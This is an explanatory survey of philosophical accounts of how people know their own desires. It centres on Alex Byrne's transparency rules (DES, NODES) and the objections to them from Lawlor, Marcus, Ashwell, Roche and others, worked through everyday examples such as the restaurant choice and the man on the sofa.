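# How people know what they want: philosophical accounts of self-knowledge of desire

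## What is it to know what one wants?

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own present mental states, such as what one feels, thinks, believes or wants. Since Descartes, most philosophers have held that people know their own minds in a markedly different way from how they know the outside world or each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) reports that they agree little about what the difference is. Most of the work has been on belief rather than desire, perhaps because it sounds silly to ask how people know what they want. The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought that asking people how they know they want to go to the movies was as foolish as asking how they know they are in pain.

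In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who wants a cup of tea. Jim knows this without having to infer it from watching himself walk to the kettle. If he tells his officemate Pam, she will believe him. Byrne thinks she is right to, and that politeness has little to do with it, because if someone brings Jim a cup of tea, he will drink it and look satisfied.

Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) describes Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep in his crib when the words "have another" go through her head and startle her. She cannot tell whether they were an instruction from some part of herself, the answer to a question she had been considering for months, or only the question. She may feel that there is a fact about whether she really wants a second child, and that it is important to find out. In Lawlor's view, she will have to work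 it out from her own memories, daydreams and twinges of feeling.

Many desires are like Jim's. In *A Puzzle about Desire*, Jared Peterson (2017) imagines a driver whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert during a heat wave, and who runs out of water while walking to get help. The man doesn't need anyone to tell him that he wants a drink. Many other desires are like Katherine's, and they need not be momentous. Lawlor includes big questions, such as whether one wants one's mother-in-law to move in, but also whether one wants to go for a run now, or wants these shoes. She sees a wide spectrum with no sharp dividing line.

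One could object that Katherine has not yet formed a desire that she could discover, and will form one only when she settles the matter. Lawlor answers that this misdescribes the search, because people in Katherine's position often feel that they already want the thing, or already don't, and merely cannot say which. That seems right as a description of the experience, but the feeling could be mistaken. Philosophers who think that people make up their minds about what they want can reply that someone could be sure there was already an answer when there wasn't.

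### What one wants and what to want

Katherine faces two questions. The first is what to want, or more broadly what to aim at, in this case whether a second child would be good for her, for her son, and for the life she hopes to lead. The second is what she already wants. Lawlor suggests that people blur the two because they seldom wonder what they want except when deciding what to do. But the answers can differ, since Katherine could decide that a second child would be a mistake and still want one, or decide that it would be a fine thing and find that she doesn't want it. Before she weighs anything, she also has to tell whether the words by the crib expressed a desire, which could compete with her other aims, or just a stray impulse.

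Richard Moran and Eric Marcus both distinguish the question of whether one wants something from the question of whether it is to be wanted, but they disagree about whether answering the second is a way of answering the first. Moran, whose book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) shaped much of the debate, holds that a rational person ordinarily does settle the first question by settling the second. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, thinks this cannot be right for cravings and similar desires, since people often desire things they would never choose.

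### Senses of "want"

Philosophers usually treat "want" and "desire" as equivalents, and use both in more than one sense. A man who boards a bus to Albuquerque by mistake may do so because he wants to go to Atlanta, even if he isn't looking forward to the trip and is going only as a punishment. Marcus calls this the "action-minus" sense, in which a person wants whatever he intends to do, and notes that speakers use it mainly when the action has not started yet or has failed. A hungry diner who complains that everything on the menu looks good and she doesn't know what she wants is instead wondering what would please her. Marcus calls this kind of desire "orectic"; "pleasure-linked" is a plainer label. Besides appetite, it covers choices such as a career, a partner or a place to live, wherever one's own enjoyment is a test of whether one chose well.

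The distinction matters because people may know the two sorts of want in different ways. On Marcus's account, a father who wants to split the breakfast bacon evenly knows that he wants this simply by knowing what he judged fair. If he also craves the bacon, he must know that in some other way.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can act on purpose without wanting to. Thomas Nagel held that anyone who intentionally pursues a goal thereby counts as desiring it. Byrne replies that Nagel offers no argument for this. Pursuing a goal takes more than belief, but the other element could be an intention rather than a desire. Ordinary speech sometimes supports Byrne, as when people drag themselves to a dinner and insist they do not want to go.

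Theories of what desire is divide in a related way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and sees having it as a good idea. On the most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential, so to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems that one has the thing and displeased when it seems that one doesn't. Both kinds of theory make a desire a matter of what a person would do or feel under the right conditions, and Peterson finds it puzzling that anyone should know such a fact as easily and as privately as Jim knows about the tea. One might have to learn how one would act from how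 one has acted, which other people can observe too.

Nora's desire is also at work in her at this moment. Ben wants new skates, and may go on wanting them for two or three months while rarely thinking about them. Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it is playing some part in a person's mind and standing while it is not. An occurrent desire can be outweighed by another, as when someone makes breakfast while longing for bed. It can even be unnoticed. A desire for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy around her old one without her ever thinking about the desire. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and regard standing desires as tendencies to produce them. But a standing desire to try new teas naturally explains why an unfamiliar tin on her boyfriend's counter delights Nora, and an account of self-knowledge that covers only occurrent desires would leave out much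 of what people know about themselves.

Wanting something is also different from wanting it most. A diner who prefers the Indian restaurant across the street may also want to eat at the sushi bar across town, and will happily go there if the Indian restaurant is closed. So a person can know each of the things she wants without knowing which she wants more. Katherine may be in this position. Lawlor remarks that "I want it and I don't" rarely lasts long as an answer, because Katherine or someone else soon asks which she wants more.

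"Katherine doesn't want another child" can mean that she lacks the desire for one, or that she desires not to have one. If she were indifferent, only the first would be true. English speakers switch between these meanings without noticing, which is usually harmless. But the difference matters for self-knowledge, because a desire not to have a child is something in the mind that one might come to know about, whereas a missing desire leaves nothing to notice. Yet people often know that they lack a desire.

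### Two kinds of access

Jim's knowledge of his desire for tea looks special in two respects, which philosophers have often failed to distinguish. The phrase "privileged access" comes from Gilbert Ryle, who used it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) for a view he meant to refute. On that view, a mind is constantly aware of its own contents, can inspect them by a kind of inner gaze, and never errs about them. Byrne rejects this view but keeps two weaker claims.

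He uses "privileged access" only for a claim about reliability. People have privileged access to their mental states if their beliefs about them, formed in the usual way, are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's mental states or about their surroundings. For example, Jim thinks it is raining because Pam came in with a wet umbrella, but the rain stopped an hour ago. He is wrong about the weather but still knows what he believes about it. He also thinks Pam wants coffee, since she usually has some at this time and is walking towards the kitchen, but she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim also believes that he himself wants tea, and it is much harder to describe a case in which he is wrong about that.

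People have "peculiar access" to their own minds if they can learn about them by a method they cannot use to learn about anyone else's. Jim must ask Pam or watch her to learn what she wants, but he can learn what he himself wants without doing either.

Neither peculiar nor privileged access guarantees the other. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* describes a clairvoyant who finds the names of supposedly winning horses popping into his head. Only he has this source, but it may be wrong most of the time. Moods are a more ordinary example. An anxious man can tell that he is anxious in a way his wife can't, yet she may still be the better judge of it. Byrne thinks the old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine! How am I?" is not far from ordinary wisdom about moods.

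A person could have privileged access to his desires, knowing them better than others do, without peculiar access, a way of knowing them that others lack. Suppose people learned about themselves exactly as they learn about their neighbours, by watching and listening. Each would still have watched himself for far longer than anyone else had. A man might discover that he wanted to leave his job by noticing how slowly he walked to it each morning. His colleagues could use the same method, but he would have observed many more mornings. This is close to Ryle's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. He thought that self-knowledge differs at most in degree from knowledge of others, and that its advantage comes from each person always being present to observe his own behaviour. Probably no one learns of a desire for tea this way, but the case is coherent, which is enough to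 show that the two kinds of access are distinct.

The meaning of "privileged access" varies, so it needs checking in each text. Peterson and many others use the phrase for both kinds together. Byrne's narrower pair of terms has nonetheless caught on. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), written for general readers of philosophy, uses both terms in much the same sense as he does.

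The tea example makes people's privileged access to their desires look more clear-cut than it is. Byrne concedes that beliefs about one's desires may be somewhat less secure than beliefs about one's beliefs. If Jim said he wanted to run the company, or to stay single forever, it would not be strange to wonder whether he really did. Katherine's privilege is even more doubtful. Only she can consult her memories and daydreams, so her access is peculiar, but a sister who has known her all her life might judge what she wants about as well as she can. If so, a theory that made her beliefs about her desires as secure as Jim's would overstate her privilege. Philosophers also dispute whether Jim's word carries weight simply because he has better information or for some other reason.

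### Can a desire go unnoticed by its owner?

The picture that Ryle attacked included the idea that people are constantly aware of their own mental states. Philosophers now call a state self-intimating if being in it is enough for knowing, or at least believing, that one is in it. If desires were self-intimating, nobody could have one without realising it, but people might still credit themselves with desires they lacked. Infallibility about desires would rule out that second error.

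Byrne considers self-intimation extremely implausible for states such as belief. In his example, Pam cannot recall a new officemate's name, though it is on the tip of her tongue. She is in no position to say that she believes his name is Andy, and nothing else in her behaviour suggests that she takes herself to believe it. On the train home, the name comes back to her. Byrne argues that she must have believed all along that he was called Andy, because otherwise nothing would explain why she recalls it later. So she had a belief without knowing that she had it. A defender might insist that Pam does, unawares, believe that she believes it. But one can then ask whether she also believes that she believes that she believes it, and the series presumably stops somewhere.

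The example concerns belief, and it counts only against the unrestricted thesis. Sydney Shoemaker, the best-known defender of self-intimation, claimed it for rational creatures who have the relevant concepts. Other philosophers make the weaker claim that anyone in certain mental states has good reason to believe that she is in them, whether or not she does. Lawlor finds self-intimation very plausible for the simplest desires, such as wanting one's thirst to go away, but she does not accept it in the cases of the run, the shoes and the second child.

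### Looking outward

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans made an observation about belief that has framed much of the later discussion. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world rather than search your mind for an opinion. You would do the same if they asked whether there will be a third world war. You therefore answer a question about your own mind by considering a question about something else. In saying what one believes, Evans wrote, "one's eyes are, so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward".

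Evans said that one *must* answer in this way, which goes too far. As Conlan, Merlo and Wright observe in *Eyes Directed Outwards* (2020), a person can truthfully reply that she has never thought about the matter and has no view, and she need not look outward to know that. The weaker claim, that one *can* settle what one believes by settling what is so, has lasted. Another worry is that thinking about the war might create an opinion, when the question was about an existing one. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Alex Byrne answers that the procedure need not reopen the inquiry, since somebody can conclude that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii merely by recalling that Obama was born in Hawaii. This answers the worry for opinions that come readily to mind, but when the question prompts fresh thought, the procedure offers no obvious way to tell a new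 opinion from an old one.

Byrne turns the observation into a rule. An epistemic rule, in his terminology, has the form "If conditions C obtain, believe that p". An everyday example is "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon." A person *follows* a rule when she believes the conclusion because she recognises that the condition holds, so nobody can follow the cloud rule under a white sky. She *tries to follow* it when she believes the conclusion because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that the condition holds. For knowledge of one's own beliefs, the rule is this:

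> BEL: If p, believe that you believe that p.

Suppose it is raining, and Jim recognises this and concludes that he believes it is raining. His conclusion is true, because recognising that it is raining involves believing it. Now suppose the rain has stopped and Jim has not noticed. He can only try to follow BEL, because his premise is false. But he cannot reason from "it is raining" unless he believes it is raining, so his conclusion that he believes it is still true. The cloud rule lacks this safeguard, since a person who is wrong about the clouds may well be wrong about the rain. Byrne calls BEL "strongly self-verifying", meaning that even an attempt to follow it produces a true belief. He allows one tiny exception, in which the belief vanishes between premise and conclusion, but ignores it because the step is so short.

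Try the same thing on somebody else and it falls apart:

> BEL-3: If p, believe that Pam believes that p.

Byrne uses BEL to explain why our access to our own beliefs is both privileged and peculiar. It is privileged because BEL gives its users true beliefs about what they believe, even when they have the facts wrong. It is peculiar because the method works only on oneself. If Jim has a quarter in his pocket and infers from this that Pam believes he does, he will almost certainly be wrong, because neither the coin nor his belief about it gives her that belief.

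Byrne admits that true beliefs are not necessarily knowledge. Conlan and colleagues argue that a person who infers "I believe that p" from "p" relies on an irrelevant reason, so her belief looks irrational even if it is reliably true. The fact that there is a quarter in someone's pocket, for example, is poor evidence that anybody believes there is. They also doubt that the inferred belief is guaranteed to be true, since a person may judge that p on one occasion without having the settled disposition that believing it involves. Byrne partly answers these objections in his exchange with Boyle. He says that people already form beliefs about their own beliefs in this way, and that these beliefs could not easily have been false, so those who deny that they are knowledge must make the case. Conlan and colleagues consider whether Byrne could avoid the problem by treating the step from "p" to "I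 believe that p" as a habit of thought instead of an inference. But then something has to explain the habit, and if the explanation is a special mechanism for detecting one's own beliefs, Byrne is left with the kind of theory he set out to avoid.

### Inner sense and the alternatives to it

According to the inner-sense theory, Jim knows that he wants tea because a mechanism inside him has detected the desire. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense" through which people perceive the operations of their own minds, and in the twentieth century David Armstrong described it as a process of self-scanning. This process takes mental states as input and produces beliefs about them, somewhat as eyesight produces beliefs about tables.

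The proposal is simple and fits a scientific view of the mind, but most of the philosophers who have written at length on desire want to avoid it, though nobody has refuted it. Byrne calls it "extravagant" because it requires a capacity that people need for nothing else, whereas an "economical" theory would use only abilities such as ordinary reasoning. He also argues that if the scanner were separate, it should sometimes fail on its own, leaving people who reason well and know what they believe, but who learn of their own itches only by noticing themselves scratching, or of their own desires only by watching what they reach for. There seem to be no such people. Shoemaker went further and argued that a rational creature with the right concepts *could not* be "self-blind" in this way. Amy Kind has replied that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, it might do so through an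 inner sense.

The accounts that try to do without a scanner fall into three families:

- On transparency accounts, a person learns what she wants by attending to the thing wanted and not to herself.
- Inferentialists hold that people commonly infer their desires from evidence about themselves, such as feelings, mental images and behaviour.
- On constitutive accounts, a desire and the knowledge or avowal of it belong together by their nature, so that no process of detection has to connect them.

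Two of these labels, "transparency" and "inference", can mislead. Most writers use "transparency" for Evans's idea of looking outward, but some, including Akeel Bilgrami, use it for self-intimation, the property a state has if nobody can be in it without knowing. The two are independent. A person might learn of one desire by considering its object and still have many others she has never learned of. "Inference" can obscure a difference between Byrne and Lawlor. Byrne defends a transparency account, but on his account people do infer what they want, so Marcus groups him with Lawlor and objects to both for making knowledge of desire inferential. Their premises are very different, though. Lawlor's Katherine starts from facts about herself, such as a pang of what could be envy on hearing of a friend's pregnancy, while the diner in Byrne's example starts from facts about restaurants.

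It is harder to see whether the outward-looking method works for desire than for belief. To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you can ask whether it is raining. No equally obvious question about the world can replace "Do I want tea?" Asking whether you have tea won't work, because people mostly want what they don't have. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich concluded that questions about what one wants cannot be recast as questions about the world, and David Finkelstein reached much the same view. Byrne thinks they can be, and proposes asking whether tea would be a desirable thing to have.

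## Can people learn what they want by judging what is desirable?

The philosopher Robert Gordon held that people ascribe beliefs to themselves by looking outward, as Evans described. Nichols and Stich replied to him that people can just as easily answer questions such as "What do you want to do?" and "What are you imagining?" They saw no way to turn these into questions about the world, so they concluded that looking outward could not be the general way people know their own minds. Finkelstein, too, could find no outward question that bears on "Do I want X?" in the way that "Is it the case that p?" bears on "Do I believe that p?"

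Someone who likes Evans's account of belief could accept all this and explain knowledge of desire in some other way. Moran and Donald Davidson divide the subject like that. They offer a theory for attitudes such as belief and leave sensations to another theory, which neither provides. Byrne wants a single theory for two reasons, which he calls economy and unity.

Byrne favors economy, which means explaining self-knowledge by ordinary abilities rather than special faculties. This is also why he rejects inner sense. BEL, his rule for belief, needs only ordinary reasoning. If people needed a special detector to know their desires, his theory would have to bring back the kind of faculty that BEL had made unnecessary.

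Byrne's argument for unity, like his case against inner sense, relies on a kind of patient who seems not to exist. One example, from the exchange between Byrne and Boyle, is a woman who knows what she believes in the usual way but has to find out what she wants as an outsider would. Nobody seems to be in that condition, so Byrne concludes that the abilities to know one's beliefs, sensations and desires occur together. If reasoning about the world is enough for learning what one believes, it should also be enough for learning what one wants. He accepts that, by the same argument, his account of belief is wrong if no outward-looking account of desire can work.

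The argument is weaker than it looks. Michael Roche, who is sympathetic to the approach, doubts in his review *Byrne on transparent introspection* that anyone would notice such a patient. Suppose a woman's inner sense for desires stops working. She could still work out what she wants from her behaviour and circumstances, and the results might feel like direct knowledge to her, as people's invented explanations of their own conduct often do. She could also still reason from "the concert would be lovely" to "I want to go." Critics accept that people can reason this way and deny only that it gives them knowledge. With these two methods, she might never discover the loss. This seems right. Unity is still a good reason to try to extend the account to desire, but it doesn't prove that the extension must succeed.

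### From the best option to a desirable one

Byrne starts with a choice of restaurants. A diner's companion asks whether she would like to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant just over the road. She thinks about the food, the sushi bar's cool Zen look, the Indian restaurant's garish décor, and the bother of crossing town. None of these is a fact about her present state of mind. She decides, probably in an instant, that the Indian restaurant is the best option, and answers that she wants to go there.

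In this version she forms the desire on the spot. Byrne thinks the method also works if she has wanted to go for some time. She may simply remember wanting to, but sometimes what comes to mind is that the Indian restaurant is the best choice, and she concludes from this that she wants to go. His first attempt at a rule is therefore as follows, with the Greek letter φ (phi) standing for any action:

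> DES*: If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ.

He considers only desires to do something, and expects no special trouble from desires of other kinds, such as wanting global warming to end.

DES* fails in two ways. First, it doesn't account for some desires that people know they have. Consider a diner who would enjoy both an Indian restaurant and a sushi bar, but slightly prefers the Indian restaurant. She easily knows that she also wants to go to the sushi bar, even though she doesn't think it's the best option.

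Following DES* also leads people to attribute to themselves desires they would disown. Suppose the diner dislikes both cuisines and doesn't much care for her companion, but if she cancelled, he would be terribly offended and refuse to publish her poetry. The Indian restaurant is the best of her bad options, so she goes. Under DES* she ought to conclude that she wants to. But as she eats a curry that is too hot for her and listens to him talk at length about his golf swing, she thinks that she really does not want to be doing this.

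Philosophers who believe that every intentional action involves a desire will say that she did want to go. Byrne replies that even if they are right, she will deny it, and a theory of self-knowledge has to explain what ordinary people say about themselves. Anyone who separates the senses of "want" as Marcus does can agree with both sides, because she wanted to go in the sense that she meant to, even though she didn't want to in the sense that the prospect held no pleasure for her.

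Both faults seem to disappear if "desirable" replaces "best":

> DES: If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

Byrne uses "desirable" in a sense from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, to mean having the qualities that cause people to desire a thing, such as being pleasant, choice or excellent. An option must be desirable on the whole, not just have a few good features. The sushi bar is desirable on the whole, since the diner would not start thinking about leftovers or takeaway pizza if the Indian restaurant turned out to be closed. Dinner with the bore is the best option but not a desirable one, so DES gives her no reason to think she wants it. Byrne hypothesizes that people *typically* learn what they want by trying to follow DES, which leaves room for other methods.

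To explain how the bored diner knows that she does not want to be there, he adds a companion rule:

> NODES: If φing is an undesirable option, believe that you don't want to φ.

This is one of the more attractive parts of the account, because a missing desire leaves nothing in the mind for an inner scanner to detect, whereas the premise of NODES is about the dinner, which people can judge. But the two rules do not explain how people know that they have no wish to count the tiles on the bathroom wall, since counting them is neither desirable nor, in any ordinary sense, undesirable.

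### The man on the sofa

The fact that something is desirable is poor evidence that a particular person wants it. In one of Byrne's examples, it would be desirable for Pam to walk the three miles to work tomorrow, because she would avoid hours in an unexpected traffic jam and be promoted for her foresight. But she does not know this and wants only to drive.

A similar objection to BEL fails because even trying to follow BEL produces a true belief, but trying to follow DES may not. For example, a man lying miserable on his sofa knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable, since the sun is shining and the exercise would cheer him up. But he doesn't want to go. He has no stronger desire to stay where he is, either, because he doesn't care what he does. Philosophers call this listless state accidie. If he concluded from the ride's desirability that he wanted to go, he would be wrong.

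Byrne therefore makes a weaker claim for DES, that it is "practically self-verifying". People who follow it usually end up with true beliefs about what they want, because people tend to want the options they know to be desirable. They also tend to want the options they wrongly believe to be desirable. A diner who mistakenly expects the sushi bar to be good will usually still want to go there, so mistakes about the world need not produce mistakes about the desire. Byrne thinks this explains privileged access to desires in basically the same way as BEL explains it for beliefs. Access is also peculiar, since the merits of the sushi bar are much weaker evidence of what anybody else wants.

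Roche questions whether a mere tendency for desire and judgement to match is strong enough to support privileged access, since every mismatch is an opportunity for error. But a weaker guarantee may fit the facts better. Byrne himself suspects that people know their desires less securely than their beliefs, as one would expect if DES is less secure than BEL.

It is harder to explain why the man on the sofa doesn't make the mistake. He knows that he doesn't want to go cycling, yet if he applied DES mechanically, he would think that he did. Byrne compares DES to the rule that dark grey clouds mean rain. Someone who sees dark grey clouds but has just heard a trusted forecaster predict a dry, overcast day won't conclude that it will rain. Something must similarly stop the man on the sofa from concluding that he wants to go cycling.

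It can't be the man's belief that he isn't going to cycle, because people often want to do things they know they won't do. Someone may really want to read a certain book this evening although he has left it elsewhere. Nor is it enough that the man intends to do something else. A diner who has settled on the Indian restaurant will still say, on finding it closed, that she also wanted Japanese food. What sets the man apart is that he sees nothing to be said for staying on the sofa and intends to stay there anyway. Byrne generalises from this. Someone who judges that φing is desirable will not conclude that she wants to φ if she believes three things about some other action, ψing (psi-ing):

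- that she intends to ψ;
- that ψing is incompatible with φing;
- that ψing is neither desirable nor better overall than φing.

The man on the sofa believes that he intends to stay there, that he can't cycle while lying down, and that staying there is neither desirable nor better than cycling. So he does not conclude that he wants to cycle.

The diner who likes both restaurants intends to eat at the Indian one, which rules out the sushi bar for tonight. But she thinks the Indian restaurant is desirable, so she does not hold the third belief on the list. She can therefore still apply DES to the sushi bar, and she rightly concludes that she wants to go there too.

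DES does not apply to the tedious dinner, because the dinner is not desirable. An evening at home with a good book would be desirable, but the diner intends to go out, she can't do both, and going out is not desirable. If the third belief were only that going out is not desirable, she would not realise that she wanted to stay in. But she thinks that going out is better overall, so she again lacks the third belief and can conclude that she would like to stay in. This is presumably why Byrne included the words "nor better overall".

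The three conditions explain why the man on the sofa doesn't think that he wants to go, but not how he knows that he doesn't want to. NODES doesn't help, because cycling is desirable. Byrne answers that the man can ask himself what is stopping him. The bicycle is right there and there is nothing desirable about staying on the sofa, so if he wanted to go, he would be going. This is sensible, but it is reasoning about himself, and an onlooker who knew as much about the sofa and the bicycle could reason in the same way. The man's only advantage over the onlooker is that he knows what he intends without having to watch himself.

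The account of desire thus depends on an account of intention. In the exchange between Byrne and Boyle, Byrne proposes another outward-looking step, from "I will φ" to "I intend to φ". People announce their intentions by saying what they will do. But a runner who knows that she will wear down her sneakers in a marathon does not think she intends to. Byrne suggests that people don't take the step when they believe their prediction rests on good evidence. The runner predicts the damage to her shoes from what she knows about running, but she doesn't rely on such evidence to conclude that she will run.

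Conlan and colleagues object that to apply this restriction, the runner must know what her belief about the future is based on, which is knowledge of her own mind that they think Byrne has not explained. Byrne suggested that his account of how people know their beliefs would cover it. They reply that this account could explain at most how someone knows that a fact is among her evidence, not how she knows which of her beliefs rest on that fact. Baker argues in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that Byrne's account of intention requires commitments that make it uneconomical. To be in a position to set DES aside, people must know what they intend, so any such commitments would also make his account of desire less economical.

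### Does the method assume what it should explain?

If a person has to know what she wants before she can tell what is desirable, DES cannot explain how she knows what she wants. Byrne considers several versions of this worry. The first and crudest is that "desirable" means "desired". DES would then become "If you want to φ, believe that you want to φ", which is perfectly reliable and useless. But if "desirable" meant "desired", an option's other features, such as being pleasant, could not help make it desirable.

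A more careful objector might accept that pleasantness counts, but add that nothing is desirable for a person unless she wants it. Byrne answers by considering how people weigh options. A philosopher notices that colleagues have begun an interesting discussion of the mind-body problem in the department lounge. She wonders whether they would applaud her remarks or whether she would commit some terrible fallacy, not whether she wants to join in. If joining in would make her late for a meeting she wants to attend, the consideration against it is that lateness is rude, not that it would frustrate her desire.

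This is easy to miss because a "reason" can be either something that explains an action or a consideration the person weighed. If she joined in because she wanted to, her desire explains why she joined in, just as a failed valve might explain why an oil rig exploded. It doesn't follow that she weighed her desire when deciding whether to join in.

More sophisticated theories connect what is desirable with what a person *would* want under ideal conditions, free of ignorance, drunkenness, depression and so on. Byrne thinks that all such theories have well-known problems, but he argues that the method would not be circular even if one of them were true. It would be circular only if the man on the sofa had to learn that cycling is desirable by first establishing that he would want to cycle if his gloom lifted, and had to consult his present desires to do so. It is much more natural to suppose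 that he first sees how enjoyable the ride would be, and infers that he would want to go if he were in a better mood.

Suppose the man is in good spirits and does want to cycle. It would be circular for him to reason that cycling must be desirable because conditions are ideal and he wants to do it. But he tells that conditions are ideal mainly by seeing that he wants what is desirable, so he must already know that cycling is desirable.

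These replies address attempts to define desirability in terms of desire. But even without such a definition, whether the Indian restaurant is desirable for someone depends a good deal on her tastes. Byrne accepts that a diner may conclude that she wants to go there partly because she knows she likes Indian food, but he denies that liking is wanting. Someone can want broccoli for her health without liking it, or like double bacon cheeseburgers without wanting one. He also suggests that people learn what they like by attending to the things they like or dislike, rather than to their own minds. When asked whether she likes a dish she is trying for the first time, a diner attends to whether it tastes good, and even a rat can tell good tastes from bad without knowing anything about itself.

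Preferences are harder to keep separate from desires. In *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, a longer defence of the approach, Roche (2023) describes someone who counts a preference for string over brass instruments as a point against learning the tuba. Roche argues that a preference is not a desire, that this one is not directly about tuba lessons, and that people may learn their preferences by looking outward too. The last point seems the safest, because preferring strings to brass is very close to wanting to play one more than the other, so the account has to explain how the person knows they have this want.

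### Two good options and one desire

The best-known criticism of Byrne's three conditions comes from Lauren Ashwell's *Deep, dark…or transparent?* (2012). Ashwell accepts that people learn what they believe by looking outward, but denies that Byrne has shown the same for desire. She first changes the sofa example so that staying there is desirable too, because it is cosy and takes no effort. The man still thinks that exercise would be desirable, and he still knows that he doesn't want any. But he no longer thinks that what he intends to do is undesirable, so Byrne's third condition is not met. Nothing then prevents him from applying DES, and he should wrongly conclude that he wants to exercise.

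Such cases can also arise without laziness. Ashwell describes a person who judges that having children in a supportive and loving home would be valuable, but finds that she has no desire to have them. She also considers the childless life she intends to lead desirable, and wants only that life.

This is a serious problem. A diner who judges both restaurants desirable and intends to go to one still wants to go to both, but a person who judges both kinds of life desirable and intends to lead one wants only that one. The two cases can be exactly alike in desirability and intention, so no blocking condition that mentions only those two things could give the right answer in both. Ashwell allows that Byrne might find further conditions, but they would have to mention something else, and the obvious difference between the two people is what they want.

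Ashwell also thinks that Byrne has the order of events wrong. Someone wondering whether to go for a run may think, "It would be best, but I just don't want to, so I'm not going." She knows that she lacks the desire before she forms the intention, so she cannot have learned it from the intention. Ashwell concedes that people usually make up their minds by thinking about the merits of the options, without consulting their desires. But in those cases their desires agree with their judgements of value, and Byrne needs his conditions only for people who intend to do something they see no point in doing. Ashwell argues that the only reason such a person can give for her intention is that she doesn't want to do the worthwhile thing, so she must already know this.

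Byrne could answer part of this with his own distinction between two kinds of reason. The man on the sofa need not have decided to stay on the grounds that he didn't want to cycle. His lack of desire may explain why he is still lying there even if he never thought about it. This is believable of a man too listless to decide anything, but it doesn't fit the runner, who cites her lack of desire, and people like her are at least as common.

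Roche reports that Byrne replied to Ashwell in his book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018). Byrne wrote that the man may see significant attractions in cycling, but a single drawback, such as how tiring it will be, may outweigh them. In that case he does not judge cycling desirable on the whole, so DES does not apply. Roche points out that this reply does not help with someone who judges the option desirable even after taking everything into account.

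Roche suggests that the man on the comfortable sofa may think cycling is desirable in some respects but undesirable all things considered, partly because of his apathy. If he does judge it desirable all things considered, he may still know that he doesn't want to cycle by inferring it from his behaviour, circumstances and feelings.

The first suggestion works better for the sofa than for the children. It is easy to believe that a tired man has lowered his opinion of cycling without noticing. But a person might think carefully about parenthood, conclude that it would be good for her all things considered, and still notice that she doesn't want it. That leaves only the other route, and taking it means admitting that DES isn't how she knows. Roche is untroubled by this, because the theory is compatible with people using more than one method. But each exception makes it more tempting to think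 that people use those other methods in the easy cases too. Ashwell makes that argument against Moran, who also holds that people know their desires by judging what is valuable. Ashwell proposes looking instead at how valuable a thing *appears* to someone, whatever she judges about it.

### How closely desire follows desirability

However one treats the exceptions, DES is reliable only if people generally want what they judge desirable. Roche admits that Byrne does little more than assert this, and tries to support it with more argument.

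People's desires ordinarily agree with their judgements about what is desirable, though philosophers discuss the exceptions because they are interesting. A woman wants to finish her business degree and thinks it would be good to do so. A father wants his children to be healthy and thinks their health desirable. Roche suggests that desire and judgement go together because they have common causes. An interest in personal identity, for example, might lead someone both to want to watch the television series *Severance* and to judge it worth watching. A person who thinks it generally undesirable to eat a lot of fatty food may still think it desirable tonight, when a restaurant is bringing back his favourite dish for one evening. People can also be wrong about what is desirable, and their desires may be wrong in the same way. A man who wants sexism in hiring to continue probably sees nothing desirable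 in ending it.

Roche does not count how often people's desires match their judgements about what is desirable, and a match would not by itself show that people use those judgements to learn what they want. The two would also match if wanting something made people think well of it. But the examples do make it plausible that someone who relied on DES would usually be right.

Cravings are the obvious difficulty. In Roche's example, Sinclair has decided that he urgently needs to quit smoking. Before his break he keeps checking his watch, glances at a colleague's purse that he knows has cigarettes in it, and says "I'd love to have a cigarette" when he means to say "coffee". He sincerely judges that smoking a cigarette would be undesirable, so under NODES he should conclude that he doesn't want one, but he is much more likely to say that he really does.

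Roche proposes that Sinclair may have only an urge and not a desire, since desires respond at least somewhat to reasons and urges may not. As Roche recognises, this fits poorly with how people talk, and it would mean that many smokers are wrong about what they want. The alternative, which seems more likely, is that Sinclair infers the desire from his anxiety and from the images of cigarettes that fill his mind, and that this evidence overrides NODES or keeps him from using it. But then, for some of the strongest desires people have, the judgement of desirability is an obstacle that other evidence has to overcome.

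Byrne might try to make DES cover cravings by relaxing the meaning of "desirable", since Sinclair presumably thinks there is *something* to be said for a cigarette. Ashwell objects that people can find something to be said for almost anything they intend to do, including staying on the sofa. If that were enough to make an option desirable, Byrne's third condition would hardly ever be met, and he could no longer explain why the man on the sofa does not think he wants to cycle.

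### An easy question and a harder one

In their 2020 review of *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, Conlan and colleagues, including the philosopher Crispin Wright, concentrate on belief and discuss desire more briefly. They find the step from "desirable" to "I want it" less strange than the step from "p" to "I believe that p". They also grant that Byrne may be able to handle people who want undesirable things, or who don't want desirable ones, with his blocking conditions and his remark that the relevant sense of "desirable" is "easy to miss". But they object that if the sense is easy to miss, the question "Is φing a desirable option?" is easy to misunderstand, while "Do I want to φ?" is not. They ask why people would settle a question they readily understand by way of one they don't.

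A defender could say that people need not ask themselves the harder question in words. Roche stresses that someone can use the method without being aware of it, and that the word "desirable" is not essential, since "good" might do as well. Similarly, people use cues that few of them could name to judge how far away a car is, and nobody counts this against the theory that they use those cues. But Evans's observation about belief was persuasive because people recognised it. When asked about a third world war, they could tell that they were thinking about the world. If people move from desirability to desire without noticing, the account of desire cannot rely on that kind of recognition and needs other evidence that they do this at all.

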